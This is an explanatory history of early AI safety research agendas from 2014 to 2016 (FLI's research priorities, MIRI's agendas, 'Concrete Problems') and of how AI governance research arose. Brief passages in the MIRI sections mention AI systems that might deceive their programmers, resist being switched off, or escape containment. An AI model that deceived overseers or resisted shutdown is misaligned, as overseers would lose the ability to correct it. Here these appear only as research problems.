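# Policy and law in the early AI safety agendas, and the rise of AI governance research

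## The agenda documents and what AI governance means

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The term also refers to the research field that studies them. Allan Dafoe, who then directed a research group on the subject at the University of Oxford, wrote in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the field was "in its infancy".

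Some questions in AI governance were in print before the field had a name. In January 2015, the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, the researcher Daniel Dewey of Oxford and the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) listed the research that they thought would keep AI safe and useful. Their *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* has questions for economists, lawyers and policymakers as well as computer scientists. Between December 2014 and July 2016, other researchers, several of whom had publicly backed that list, published three more lists of problems in AI safety, all of them technical.

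### What a research agenda does

A research agenda is a published list of open problems, with some argument that they matter and that someone could make progress on them now. An old field can manage without one because doctoral students inherit problems from their supervisors and grant committees can recognise a good proposal, but a new field lacks both the supervisors and the committees. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg's closing report on the Oxford institute where he worked, describes how the founders of a field build it. They convince other researchers that a topic deserves study and show that progress is possible. They also write research agendas, set up organisations and, if all goes well, help direct money towards the work.

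Students are the most obvious readers of a research agenda. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, learned this before it had an agenda. In MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, admitted that many graduate students were asking which papers they should write about the arrival of very capable AI, but experienced professors were not. Some of the students' advisers also told him that finding good projects for students took up a lot of their time, and that they would welcome proposals from somebody else. So he planned to publish short project descriptions in 2014. When MIRI later collected its technical papers under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, it hoped that the open problems in them would be "a guide for researchers eager to do early work".

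Funders also read research agendas, and the 2015 list was tied unusually directly to a grant programme. It accompanied an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. Four days after the letter was published, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced a gift of $10 million for grants to fund the research it called for. The money went through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit organisation behind the letter, and Jesse Galef described its purpose in FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* as a global research programme to keep AI beneficial. FLI also circulated a longer companion to the list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, to suggest topics to grant applicants. The survey expresses the hope that nobody will hold back a relevant topic because it is missing from the survey.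 This caveat was probably included because applicants were expected to choose their topics from the survey.

### The organisations

Six bodies recur in this history. Two of them are research institutes that worried about advanced AI well before most computer scientists did.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, while working there. Dafoe's governance group was part of FHI from 2017 until 2021, when it left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after years of conflict with its parent faculty over hiring and fundraising.

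MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute, had a narrower focus. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a 2015 post that FLI published under the name of MIRI researcher Nate Soares, described MIRI as an institute for "studying the technical challenges of ensuring desirable behavior from highly advanced AI agents". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that broad public communication and policy change had become its top priority, because its staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time. MIRI, whose published agenda once consisted only of mathematics, now campaigns for governments to halt the most advanced AI development.

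FLI is the youngest of the three. According to its own *Our history*, it held its launch event at MIT in May 2014 and a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for AI researchers and experts in economics, law and ethics. The research-priorities document grew out of that conference.

The two companies are DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in San Francisco in December 2015. DeepMind's three co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed FLI's letter. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who also signed, helped start OpenAI eleven months later.

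Open Philanthropy was the largest funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion, across AI and many other causes.

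### The documents

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the research-priorities document with suggestions from attendees of the Puerto Rico conference. Galef announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) on 11 January. *AI Magazine* printed the document later that year, and the three posted a copy online again in 2016. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, about nine months too late. The document has a short-term part, which covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, and a long-term part about systems that might match or surpass people at most mental tasks.

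MIRI published its first technical agenda, by Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein, on 23 December 2014, just before the conference. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives three challenges as the agenda's starting point: making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people give it, specifying good goals formally, and making the system cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. In July 2016 four MIRI researchers added a second agenda, closer to the machine learning methods companies were using by then. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) said the institute would divide its research time about equally between the two.

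A month before that second agenda, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research teams, released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four co-authors from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. It describes five practical problems related to accidents, meaning unintended harm from a badly specified objective, a careless training process or another implementation mistake.

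The people behind these documents overlapped a good deal. FLI's letter called for research "from economics, law and philosophy to computer security", and its list of prominent signatories includes Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky from the MIRI agendas and Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt from "Concrete Problems". Signing a letter takes little effort, so this is weak evidence about how highly they ranked legal or economic research, but it does make it hard to argue that they thought such research pointless.

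### Five kinds of question

Writers on these subjects use several labels that partly overlap, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

Technical safety is the work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), the Oxford group's research agenda, puts technical questions about how AI is built under safety, and the institutions and contexts in which AI is built and used under governance. In a typical technical question, Amodei and his co-authors ask how a designer can stop an office-cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when doing so lets it clean faster. An engineer can work on this without an opinion about who should own the robot or who should pay for the damage.

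AI governance is the broadest of the labels. Dafoe's later overview chapter, *AI Governance*, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, stresses that governance "consists of much more than acts of governments", since companies, professions and publics also set norms. Questions in AI governance are typically about a whole situation, such as what would keep rival companies and countries from neglecting safety in a race to build the most capable system.

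AI policy is narrower, and means the decisions that governments and companies make about AI. For example, if automation puts many people out of work, a government could respond with apprenticeships, different taxes, or a basic income for everybody. Russell and colleagues listed all of these as options for study. Policy requires someone to choose among such options, unlike norms, which are more diffuse and are not put to a vote.

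AI law is the part of AI governance that courts and regulators can enforce, together with the scholarship about it. One question it covers is what legal framework would let self-driving cars bring their safety benefits if manufacturers can expect a lawsuit over every death that still occurs. Legal scholars were writing about robots before 2015, and Russell and colleagues cited one of them, Ryan Calo, who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission for the United States.

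The term "strategic research" comes from MIRI and FHI. MIRI used it for work on the probable course of the future and on steps that people could take today to improve it. Muehlhauser's example from 2013 was how well policymakers will handle AI of human-level generality. FLI's survey includes a similar question, whether anyone could keep a large AI project secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Such questions are strategic because they come before the choice of a remedy. People who agree on the answers may still disagree about whether the world needs a treaty or better mathematics.

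Some problems fall into more than one of these categories. The research-priorities document raises "meaningful human control" first as a legal and ethical question, about how to define it for autonomous weapons, and again as a computer science question, about how to design a vehicle or weapon so that a person can take over. Russell and colleagues also suggested judging a policy by whether anyone can verify compliance with it. A legislature can write the rule, but inspectors need a way to tell who has broken it, and engineers may have to devise one. Later researchers called such work technical AI governance, meaning technical research that serves governance, for instance by measuring what a model can do.

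The labels also shifted. Before 2017, a person interested in how governments might respond to advanced AI would probably have called the subject "strategy" or "policy". In 2019 Dafoe still used both words alongside "governance" in the title of a set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. The slides define governance to include norms, policies, institutions and laws. A search for "AI governance" will therefore miss some of the earlier work.

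### Timeline, 2014 to 2019

Most of the Oxford dates here come from Sandberg.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | FLI holds its launch event at MIT. |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
| 23 December 2014 | MIRI releases its first technical agenda. |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI holds the Puerto Rico conference. |
| 11 January 2015 | FLI announces the open letter, with the research-priorities document attached. |
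| 15 January 2015 | Musk announces $10 million for research grants. FHI researchers later win $1.8 million in the first round. |
| December 2015 | OpenAI begins work. |
| 2016 | The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both with ties to FHI, open. |
| June 2016 | Amodei, Olah and their co-authors release "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". |
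| 27 July 2016 | MIRI announces its second agenda. |
| 2017 | Dafoe joins FHI and starts the Governance of AI Program. He finishes the first draft of its research agenda in July. |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes the first of two large grants to FHI, £1.6 million. |
| 2018 | FHI and other organisations publish a report on malicious uses of AI. |
| 27 August 2018 | Dafoe releases version 1.0 of the governance agenda. |
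| 2018 | Open Philanthropy grants FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. |
| June 2019 | FLI posts Dafoe's slides on AI strategy, policy and governance. |

The first draft of an agenda for AI governance came about two and a half years after the research-priorities document. The events in between can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Two claims about the split

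One claim is that the technical-only agendas slowed governance research. If students and funders use agendas to decide what to study and support, then lists of only mathematics and machine learning topics would have drawn talent and money towards those subjects, and somebody who might have written a good thesis on AI treaties in 2015 would have worked on decision theory or dropped the topic. This would be true only if the lists' readers included people who would otherwise have done governance research, or funders who would have paid for it. The research-priorities document complicates the claim, because it included policy questions in 2015 and had more famous signatories. The claim also depends on what counts as governance research, since legal scholarship on robots predates all the agendas, while the Oxford programme on advanced AI began in 2017.

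The other claim is that the split left governments short of technical expertise, because people who learned AI safety as a purely technical subject never learned to advise a ministry, and people who learned governance never learned enough about the systems they wanted to govern. For this to be true, governments must have lacked such expertise to a degree that mattered, and the separation of the fields must have been a cause, alongside or ahead of others such as public-sector salaries and hiring rules. The two claims are independent, since when a field starts doesn't determine whether it trains good advisers.

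## What the 2015 research-priorities document asked about economics, law and policy

The research-priorities document came from a conference in Puerto Rico, whose programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), starts with four overview talks. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, spoke on AI and the law, and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT spoke on economics. The computer scientist Richard Sutton talked about how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell about the long-term future. Each subject then had a three-hour session, so law and economics took up half of the main programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The future of artificial intelligence*, described the outcome as a set of priorities for "technical, legal, and economic challenges". He ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose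 co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the conference.

Computer scientists had more influence over the document than over the conference programme. The conference's scientific organising committee had eleven members, including Brynjolfsson but no lawyer. In their acknowledgements, Russell and colleagues thank eighteen people by name for feedback, of whom only Calo and Heather Roff worked mainly on law or the ethics of war. Calo wrote about drones, driverless cars and privacy, and had testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Roff, then at the University of Denver, spoke in Puerto Rico on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* describes her as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded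 the campaign. Russell and colleagues cite two works by each of them, Calo's under liability and Roff's under weapons, which suggests that their advice went into those sections.

### Economic impact

The first of the four economics items is to forecast which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and how this will affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and different kinds of information workers. Russell and colleagues mention the view that AI will make humanity much richer overall. They add that automation may push incomes further towards a power law, in which a few people at the top receive a very large share, and that the resulting gap may follow lines of race, class and gender.

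The second item is about markets other than labour. Firms can train AI systems to predict how people and markets behave, which could disrupt finance, insurance and many consumer markets. Russell and colleagues suggest identifying the markets at risk by looking for those that are very complex and very profitable to anyone who can handle that complexity.

Only the third item is about policy. Besides the apprenticeships, tax changes and basic income mentioned earlier, it covers education, the minimum wage and labor-intensive building projects. Russell and colleagues also considered groups of people who don't need to work, such as aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar, and asked why some of these groups flourish while others don't. Unemployment goes together with unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, so a government that replaced lost wages might still leave people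 miserable. Russell and colleagues wanted research on which policies and norms could prevent that.

Finally, Russell and colleagues call for better economic measures. Real GDP per capita, the inflation-adjusted value of what a country produces per person, may miss both benefits and harms in a heavily automated economy, so a government that relied on it could misjudge whether its policies were helping.

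Much of this came from people at the conference. The three speakers in the economics session were Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, and Russell and colleagues cite work by all of them. In 2015, an economist could have started on most of these questions with ordinary data and without a view on superintelligence.

### Law and ethics

The part on law and ethics contains seventeen questions, seven of them about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Russell and colleagues ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and whether a ban is workable, given that it would need a precise definition of autonomy and some means of enforcement. They also ask how armies would fit the weapons into a chain of command if they were legal, whether politicians might become more willing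 to fight if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk, and whether two autonomous systems might start a war by accident.

The wording of this item changed during 2015. In Russell and colleagues' version of 23 January, the aim was a command structure arranged so that "responsibility and liability be distributed". In the later version, responsibility had to "remain associated with specific human actors". This is a much stronger requirement, because distributed responsibility could leave nobody to put on trial. The later version also added a question about whether oppressors and terrorists would come to prefer these weapons.

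The first question under machine ethics is how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against a near-certain, expensive loss of property. A programmer has to settle that trade-off in advance for every car of the same model. The next two questions are therefore how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should involve the public, and whether there should be national standards for such choices.

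Under privacy, Russell and colleagues ask how the right to privacy should limit what AI systems may infer from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails. Recordings that no official had time to watch or listen to used to be fairly harmless, but AI software can go through all of them. The item on professional ethics is about the role computer scientists should play in law and ethics. It mostly lists existing efforts, such as a panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2008–09, and Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI.

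### The liability example

The remaining item, on liability, has the document's only worked example. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on US roads, Russell and colleagues write, carmakers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". An earlier version in the conference programme uses 32,000 deaths and 16,000 lawsuits. In both versions, the people saved would not know that they would otherwise have died, but the families of those killed would know whose car was involved.

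Russell and colleagues do not compare the legal frameworks that might let the public have the safer cars. They refer the reader to an article by David Vladeck, a Georgetown University law professor who spoke in the session on law and ethics. A simple example with invented prices can show how different rules would affect a carmaker.

Suppose every car is self-driving, 20,000 people a year still die in crashes, and the damages for each death are $5 million. Suppose also that the makers could prevent 5,000 of those deaths a year with an upgrade that costs them $10 billion a year. The upgrade would prevent $25 billion of harm a year, so it is worth the cost, but whether the makers install it depends on who pays for the deaths.

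| Liability rule | Makers pay for | Bill without upgrade | Bill with upgrade | Do they gain by upgrading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | every death, however careful they were | $100 billion | $75 billion | Yes, by $15 billion |
| Negligence, judged against human drivers | deaths only if the cars are less safe than human drivers | $0 | $0 | No, they lose $10 billion |
| Negligence, judged by worthwhile precautions | deaths that a precaution worth its cost would have prevented | $25 billion | $0 | Yes, by $15 billion |
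| Immunity, with a public fund for victims | nothing | $0 | $0 | No, they lose $10 billion |

Strict liability gives makers a reason to keep improving self-driving cars, but it may also stop them from selling any. When a human driver causes a crash, the driver or an insurer usually pays, and the carmaker pays only if the car was defective. Under strict liability, a switch to self-driving cars would therefore raise the makers' bill from a small amount to $100 billion a year, even though half as many people would die.

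The makers could try to recover the money through higher prices. If human drivers and their insurers had been paying the full $5 million for each of 40,000 deaths, the switch would save them $200 billion. They could pay the makers another $100 billion for the cars and still be better off, and strict liability would do no harm. If drivers had been paying only $1 million per death, perhaps because their insurance policies had low limits, they would save just $40 billion, and the cars would sell only if buyers paid a lot for the added safety itself. So the dispute over strict liability depends largely on how much of the cost of a fatal crash human drivers already bear.

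Judging makers by whether they took worthwhile precautions comes out best in the table, because only careless makers pay. But a judge or jury then has to decide which changes to the software were available, what they would have cost and how many deaths they would have prevented. That takes people who understand the software, a problem Russell and colleagues raise in the same item. They write that governments will have to decide how to bring in the relevant expertise, and suggest a panel of professionals and academics or the robotics commission that Calo had proposed. They also ask whether existing software and internet law should cover AI or whether AI needs its own body of law.

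### Two policy questions and six criteria

The part on law and ethics ends with two general questions about public policy. One is which policies are worth studying and how a government might enact them. In January the question stopped at "worth studying", and the three authors added the words about enactment later. The other question is how to judge whether a policy is any good, for which they offer six possible criteria:

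- whether anyone can verify compliance;
- whether anyone can enforce it;
- how much it reduces risk;
- whether it avoids stifling desirable technology;
- how likely governments are to adopt it;
- whether it can adapt as circumstances change.

Russell and colleagues don't rank these criteria or apply them to a case, and the criteria can conflict sharply. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons, for example, might reduce risk a good deal if every army obeyed it. But inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because a drone that waits for a person's approval before it fires can look just like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, and for that reason far fewer armies would accept it.

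### How much of the document is about policy

The main text of the version that the three authors posted in 2016 has about 5,070 words, without headings and citations.

| Part | Words, approximately | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 475 | 9% |
| Short-term: economic impact | 450 | 9% |
| Short-term: law and ethics | 580 | 11% |
| Short-term: computer science | 1,420 | 28% |
| Long-term: computer science | 2,030 | 40% |
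| Conclusion | 110 | 2% |

Economics, law and ethics together make up about a fifth of the text. The two general policy questions and their six criteria take up only about 100 words, or 2%. The version by Russell and colleagues in *AI Magazine* puts them under their own heading, "Policy Questions". Within the short-term part alone, the non-technical topics fill about 42%.

The long-term part has no comparable questions about economics, law or policy. It has the same four headings as the short-term computer science: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that meeting them has no bad side effects), security and control. The topics beneath them include software that rewrites itself, ways to contain a dangerous system, and systems that do not resist being switched off. Law comes up once, to explain why human values are hard to specify. Nobody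 knows how to turn an entire body of law into a utility function, a numerical statement of what a system should aim for, and a literal version would work badly because legislators count on people to interpret their laws sensibly. The long-term part does not cover who should control a machine more capable than people, or what governments should do while companies compete to build one.

Russell and colleagues give no reason for this arrangement. The most likely reason is that the lawyers and economists they consulted worked on cars, weapons and jobs, which were already pressing issues, and that the law session in Puerto Rico covered the same topics. They did warn that their list of examples was not exhaustive. Still, a law student who read the document in 2015 could easily have concluded that lawyers should work on drones and driverless cars and leave superintelligence to mathematicians.

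It is hard to know how many people read that far. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on the day the letter appeared. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put the number at more than 4,000 a week later, and Russell and colleagues later reported over 8,000. But these people signed the letter, not the research-priorities document, and the letter mentions economics and law in a single sentence. The campaign welcomed the document's questions about weapons but complained that few journalists had reviewed it seriously.

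### The long-term questions in FLI's survey

Some of the missing questions are in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the longer companion that FLI circulated to grant applicants. Its last section, "Policy and Collaboration", takes up one of its 27 pages. FLI begins by claiming that good policies helped the world avoid global disasters with nuclear technology and biotechnology. It gives the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for moving genes between organisms, and then asks what the equivalent would be for AI.

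A policy might apply to one organisation, one country or the whole world, and it might be a binding regulation or a voluntary guideline. It might target software, hardware, particular projects or individual researchers. FLI raises the possibility of security clearances and classified information, and asks how anyone could monitor and track the development of general AI and whether new governance structures would be necessary. It repeats the six criteria from the shorter document with a little more explanation, noting, for instance, that a policy is easier to adopt when it benefits the people whose support it needs. It also asks what happens if one country bans a technology while others invest heavily in it, a question that has remained difficult ever since.

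The survey's section on forecasting has more such questions. FLI asks under what conditions governments would ban or nationalise AI projects, and how likely the major governments are to monitor or shut down serious attempts at general AI. It suggests studying the Concorde airliner, the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station to learn when countries collaborate on big technical projects. It also asks what would happen if several AI projects approached superintelligence at about the same time. Some writers thought this would be more dangerous because no competitor would want to slow down, while others thought it would be safer because the competitors could monitor one another.

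These questions are recognisably AI governance. In the survey, FLI thanks Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, for a list of strategic research projects, so some of the questions probably came from him, though MIRI's own technical agenda did not include them. Readers had to get through more than twenty pages, mostly on computer science, to find them. The questions are bare lists with hardly any methods or literature attached, so a lawyer or political scientist would have needed somebody to turn them into projects before starting work.

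### The Singapore Consensus

Russell and Tegmark helped to write another list of priorities ten years later. Both were on the eight-member planning committee for a conference that Singapore's government held there on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), came out on 8 May. It limits its scope to technical AI safety research, "excluding AI policy research", and omits the 2015 document's parts on jobs, liability and weapons law. It keeps much of the 2015 vocabulary, still pairing verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and using control as one of its three main headings.

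Song and colleagues write that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, and some of their topics exist mainly to help policymakers. These include research on tracking where AI chips are, and on hardware that could reveal or block certain uses of those chips, perhaps even to check compliance with an international agreement. This work is technical AI governance, and it serves the 2015 criterion of verifiable compliance. They also include a short passage, closer to the earlier law and ethics questions, on how institutions and norms might adapt once AI systems act on their own.

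The narrow scope may be partly diplomatic. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that an earlier AI summit in Paris had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore's government was "clever to say yes, there is an agreement". Researchers from the United States and China can agree more easily that somebody should study how to test a model than on who should regulate it. By 2025 policy researchers also had their own centres and agendas, so it mattered less if a technical list left them out. Two people who put law and economics into the 2015 document were content to leave policy out of this one, so a purely technical agenda is, by itself, poor evidence that its writers thought policy unimportant.

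In the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) again exclude policy research and describe their text as "not a policy document". But they now include a note that sorts the technical priorities into seven policy areas, such as child safety and cyber misuse, for people who fund research or set standards. They also give a main heading to societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse that were not prevented. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars remain out of scope, so the 2015 liability example would now be excluded both as policy research and as a question about a narrow system.

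## Why MIRI's agendas left out policy and law

MIRI decided to focus on technical problems well before it released its first agenda in December 2014. It published its reasons in April 2013 and again in June 2014, and it did not call questions about governments and institutions unimportant either time.

### Choosing mathematics in 2013

For years MIRI had put much of its effort into publicity, mainly through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In early 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less of this and move its research towards mathematics. Its past research had included strategic research, expository research, which explained what specialists already knew, and research on "Friendly AI", its name at the time for what most researchers now call aligned AI. The Friendly AI research was about how to build a system that could keep improving itself without losing humane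 values.

MIRI thought more good strategic research would be very valuable. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, would spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had already spent most of his time from January to March on it. But it would get only a minority of the research budget, partly because good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and analytical ability to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because the people who had done most of the thinking had not written it up clearly.

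MIRI also believed it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had done more technical work on it than anyone else, and a small mathematics workshop cost only about $5,000.

Finally, MIRI expected academics to take up mathematics more readily than strategic research. A mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without agreeing that AI is dangerous. Strategic research depends on several contested assumptions, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and a reader who rejects one of them may stop there. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of one of its results within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog. This is only one case, and Gowers's interest in the mathematics doesn't necessarily lead to an interest in AI safety.

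MIRI used the same reasoning to postpone philosophy. It divided Friendly AI research into mathematical problems and philosophical ones, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state precisely. It put off the philosophical problems because good work on them was hard to buy and wouldn't win academic attention quickly. Leaving out policy was part of this general preference for problems that could be stated precisely, and questions about institutions rarely can be.

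MIRI didn't discuss legal scholarship, and its reasons don't apply very well to law. Law professors already had salaries and journals, and Calo could write about liability for robots without having an opinion on the orthogonality thesis. Only the comparative advantage point clearly applies, since MIRI's researchers were not lawyers.

Muehlhauser's and Yudkowsky's reasons also differed somewhat. In October 2013 they talked about MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and with Steinhardt and Amodei, who later worked together on "Concrete Problems". In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, Muehlhauser argued that some strategic insights would only come from trying to build a Friendly AI. One example was how likely a failed attempt was to produce something even worse than an AI indifferent to people. He also thought that technical problems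 attracted smarter people, whom he could then interest in strategy. He had recruited some of the workshop participants to a reading group he was starting on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Yudkowsky thought civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and probably wouldn't start, so he described the mission as "just go do it." He had little hope that an AI project thirty years later could add MIRI's results to a nearly finished system. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning, far more than any existing AI project did.

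Steinhardt pointed out that if safety has to be built in from the beginning, there is less technical work to do but much more outreach, because somebody has to reach the builders early. MIRI was cutting its outreach at the time. Given Yudkowsky's own premises, Steinhardt's point is a good argument for policy work, since a law can apply to builders whom nobody manages to persuade.

### Leaving strategy to others

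In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would finish a few strategic projects and then leave most such work to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers". It would also leave most public outreach to these three organisations and Russell. They had university affiliations and impressive advisory boards, and MIRI thought their outreach was already succeeding. AI researchers who had heard the warnings were beginning to ask what the technical agenda was and what they and their students could do. MIRI could answer them, and it believed nobody else was offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research.

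This division of labour made sense as long as the other organisations did their share of the work, but in June 2014 only FHI could. FLI had held its launch event a month earlier, and the words "if they hire researchers" show that MIRI knew the arrangement depended on staff who had not yet been hired. FHI had people working on strategy, but Dafoe's governance programme there began only in 2017.

The agenda presents a list of mathematical problems and a case for their urgency. When Soares and Fallenstein explain why MIRI chose those problems, they mention neither FHI's role nor strategic research. Readers in 2015 could not have learned from the agenda that MIRI was counting on somebody else to work on the rest.

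### A policy question and the four tests

Soares and Fallenstein used four tests to choose the problems in MIRI's agenda. Two of the four tests were that a problem be tractable and uncrowded. A tractable problem was concrete enough for someone to make progress on it immediately, without a working design for a smarter-than-human system. An uncrowded problem was one that few people were studying and that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve along the way. They left out program verification, which they call absolutely crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it.

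A problem also had to be focused, so that solving it would help people design aligned systems in particular and not just more capable ones. Last, it had to be unsafe to delegate to an AI system. Computer vision fails this test, because a system with poor eyesight and good engineering skills would have its own reasons to improve its eyesight. But if a system has an incentive to deceive its programmers, they can't trust it to remove that incentive.

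The shutdown problem, one of MIRI's own, meets all four. The task is to find preferences that would make a system switch itself off when somebody presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press. A policy question, by comparison, is who checks that a laboratory keeps a safety rule, such as a ban on connecting a new system to the internet until outsiders have tested it.

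| Test | The shutdown problem | Who checks that a laboratory keeps a safety rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Yes, in small toy versions | Doubtful |
| Uncrowded | Yes | Yes, for advanced AI |
| Focused on designing aligned systems | Yes | No |
| Unsafe to delegate to AI | Yes | Yes |

Whether policy research was tractable at the time is debatable. In 2014 a researcher could have compared how inspectors check nuclear plants, airlines and biology laboratories, but would have had trouble applying the lessons, because nobody knew what a smarter-than-human system would be made of or what an inspector should look for. Soares made the test stricter in March 2015, when he wrote that such early research should be technical whenever possible "so that clear progress can be shown". Policy research fits that standard less well, because no proof can settle whether an inspectorate is well designed.

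The question fails the test of focus, since even a perfect inspectorate would not show anyone how to design an aligned system. But the test was meant to prevent people from building powerful systems long before they know how to use them safely, and an inspectorate that held back unsafe projects would serve the same purpose. Soares and Fallenstein also applied the test flexibly to their own topics. They admitted that decision theory and the study of reasoning under logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory, and that progress on them might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. They kept both topics because they expected a much larger benefit for aligned systems.

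The question is most useful for deciding which enforcement work could be delegated to software. A laboratory could use software to search its records for violations, but inspectors couldn't rely on what a deceptive system reported about itself. People would also have to decide who has the authority to punish the laboratory.

The tests didn't cause MIRI to leave policy out, because the strategic decisions of 2013 and 2014 had already removed non-technical problems. Soares and Fallenstein say at the start that they cover technical research, so they used the tests to choose among technical problems. Soares's March 2015 summary has only three tests, omitting focus, but its example problems are just as technical.

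Politics does come up twice in the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein warn that total control of a superintelligent system could put unprecedented power "into the hands of a small few". They treat this mainly as a matter for philosophers and largely set it aside, remarking that the designers of such systems will have an enormous responsibility. Near the end, they cite a 1994 prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous software unless it was made safe. Soares and Fallenstein worry instead that society might fail to reject unsafe systems, and they call for more alignment research in response. A lawyer would probably ask which official could ban such a system, and on what evidence.

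### The 2016 agenda

MIRI's second agenda has the same limits. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out eight research topics on which design principles would best keep the behaviour of learning systems in line with their operators' interests. They ask, for example, how to make a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease without filling the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. None of the topics is about policy, and they take the operators' own interests as given.

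The topic closest to the inspection question is informed oversight. Taylor and her co-authors ask how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance accurately. A safety inspector would need similar help. But the overseer here is whoever is training the system, and the agenda doesn't cover whom that person answers to or what happens if their employer doesn't want to hear bad news.

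In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues were more open about leaving out policy and law than Soares and Fallenstein had been. They expected the alignment problem to need specialists from several disciplines. For a more general overview, including questions outside computer science, they referred readers to the research-priorities document of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which also covered policy. But MIRI's staffing didn't change. In its strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) assigned at least eleven people to the two technical agendas, while Soares, by then its executive director, would spend part of his time writing about strategy and forecasting.

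### The argument on LessWrong

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on the discussion site LessWrong, had objected to these priorities before either agenda existed. In 2013 he argued with Muehlhauser in the comments on his own post, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, which was about whether a small group trying to build a Friendly AI could trust its own judgement. The argument moved on to whether MIRI should be doing such technical work at all.

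Dai thought that the work might do more harm than good. Problems in Friendly AI are close to the problems of building any general AI, so some of the people MIRI attracted might end up making AI more capable, which would leave less time for other remedies. He saw no such danger in getting people interested in strategy, and very few talented people were working on it. He didn't understand why MIRI's workshops were only about Friendly AI theory.

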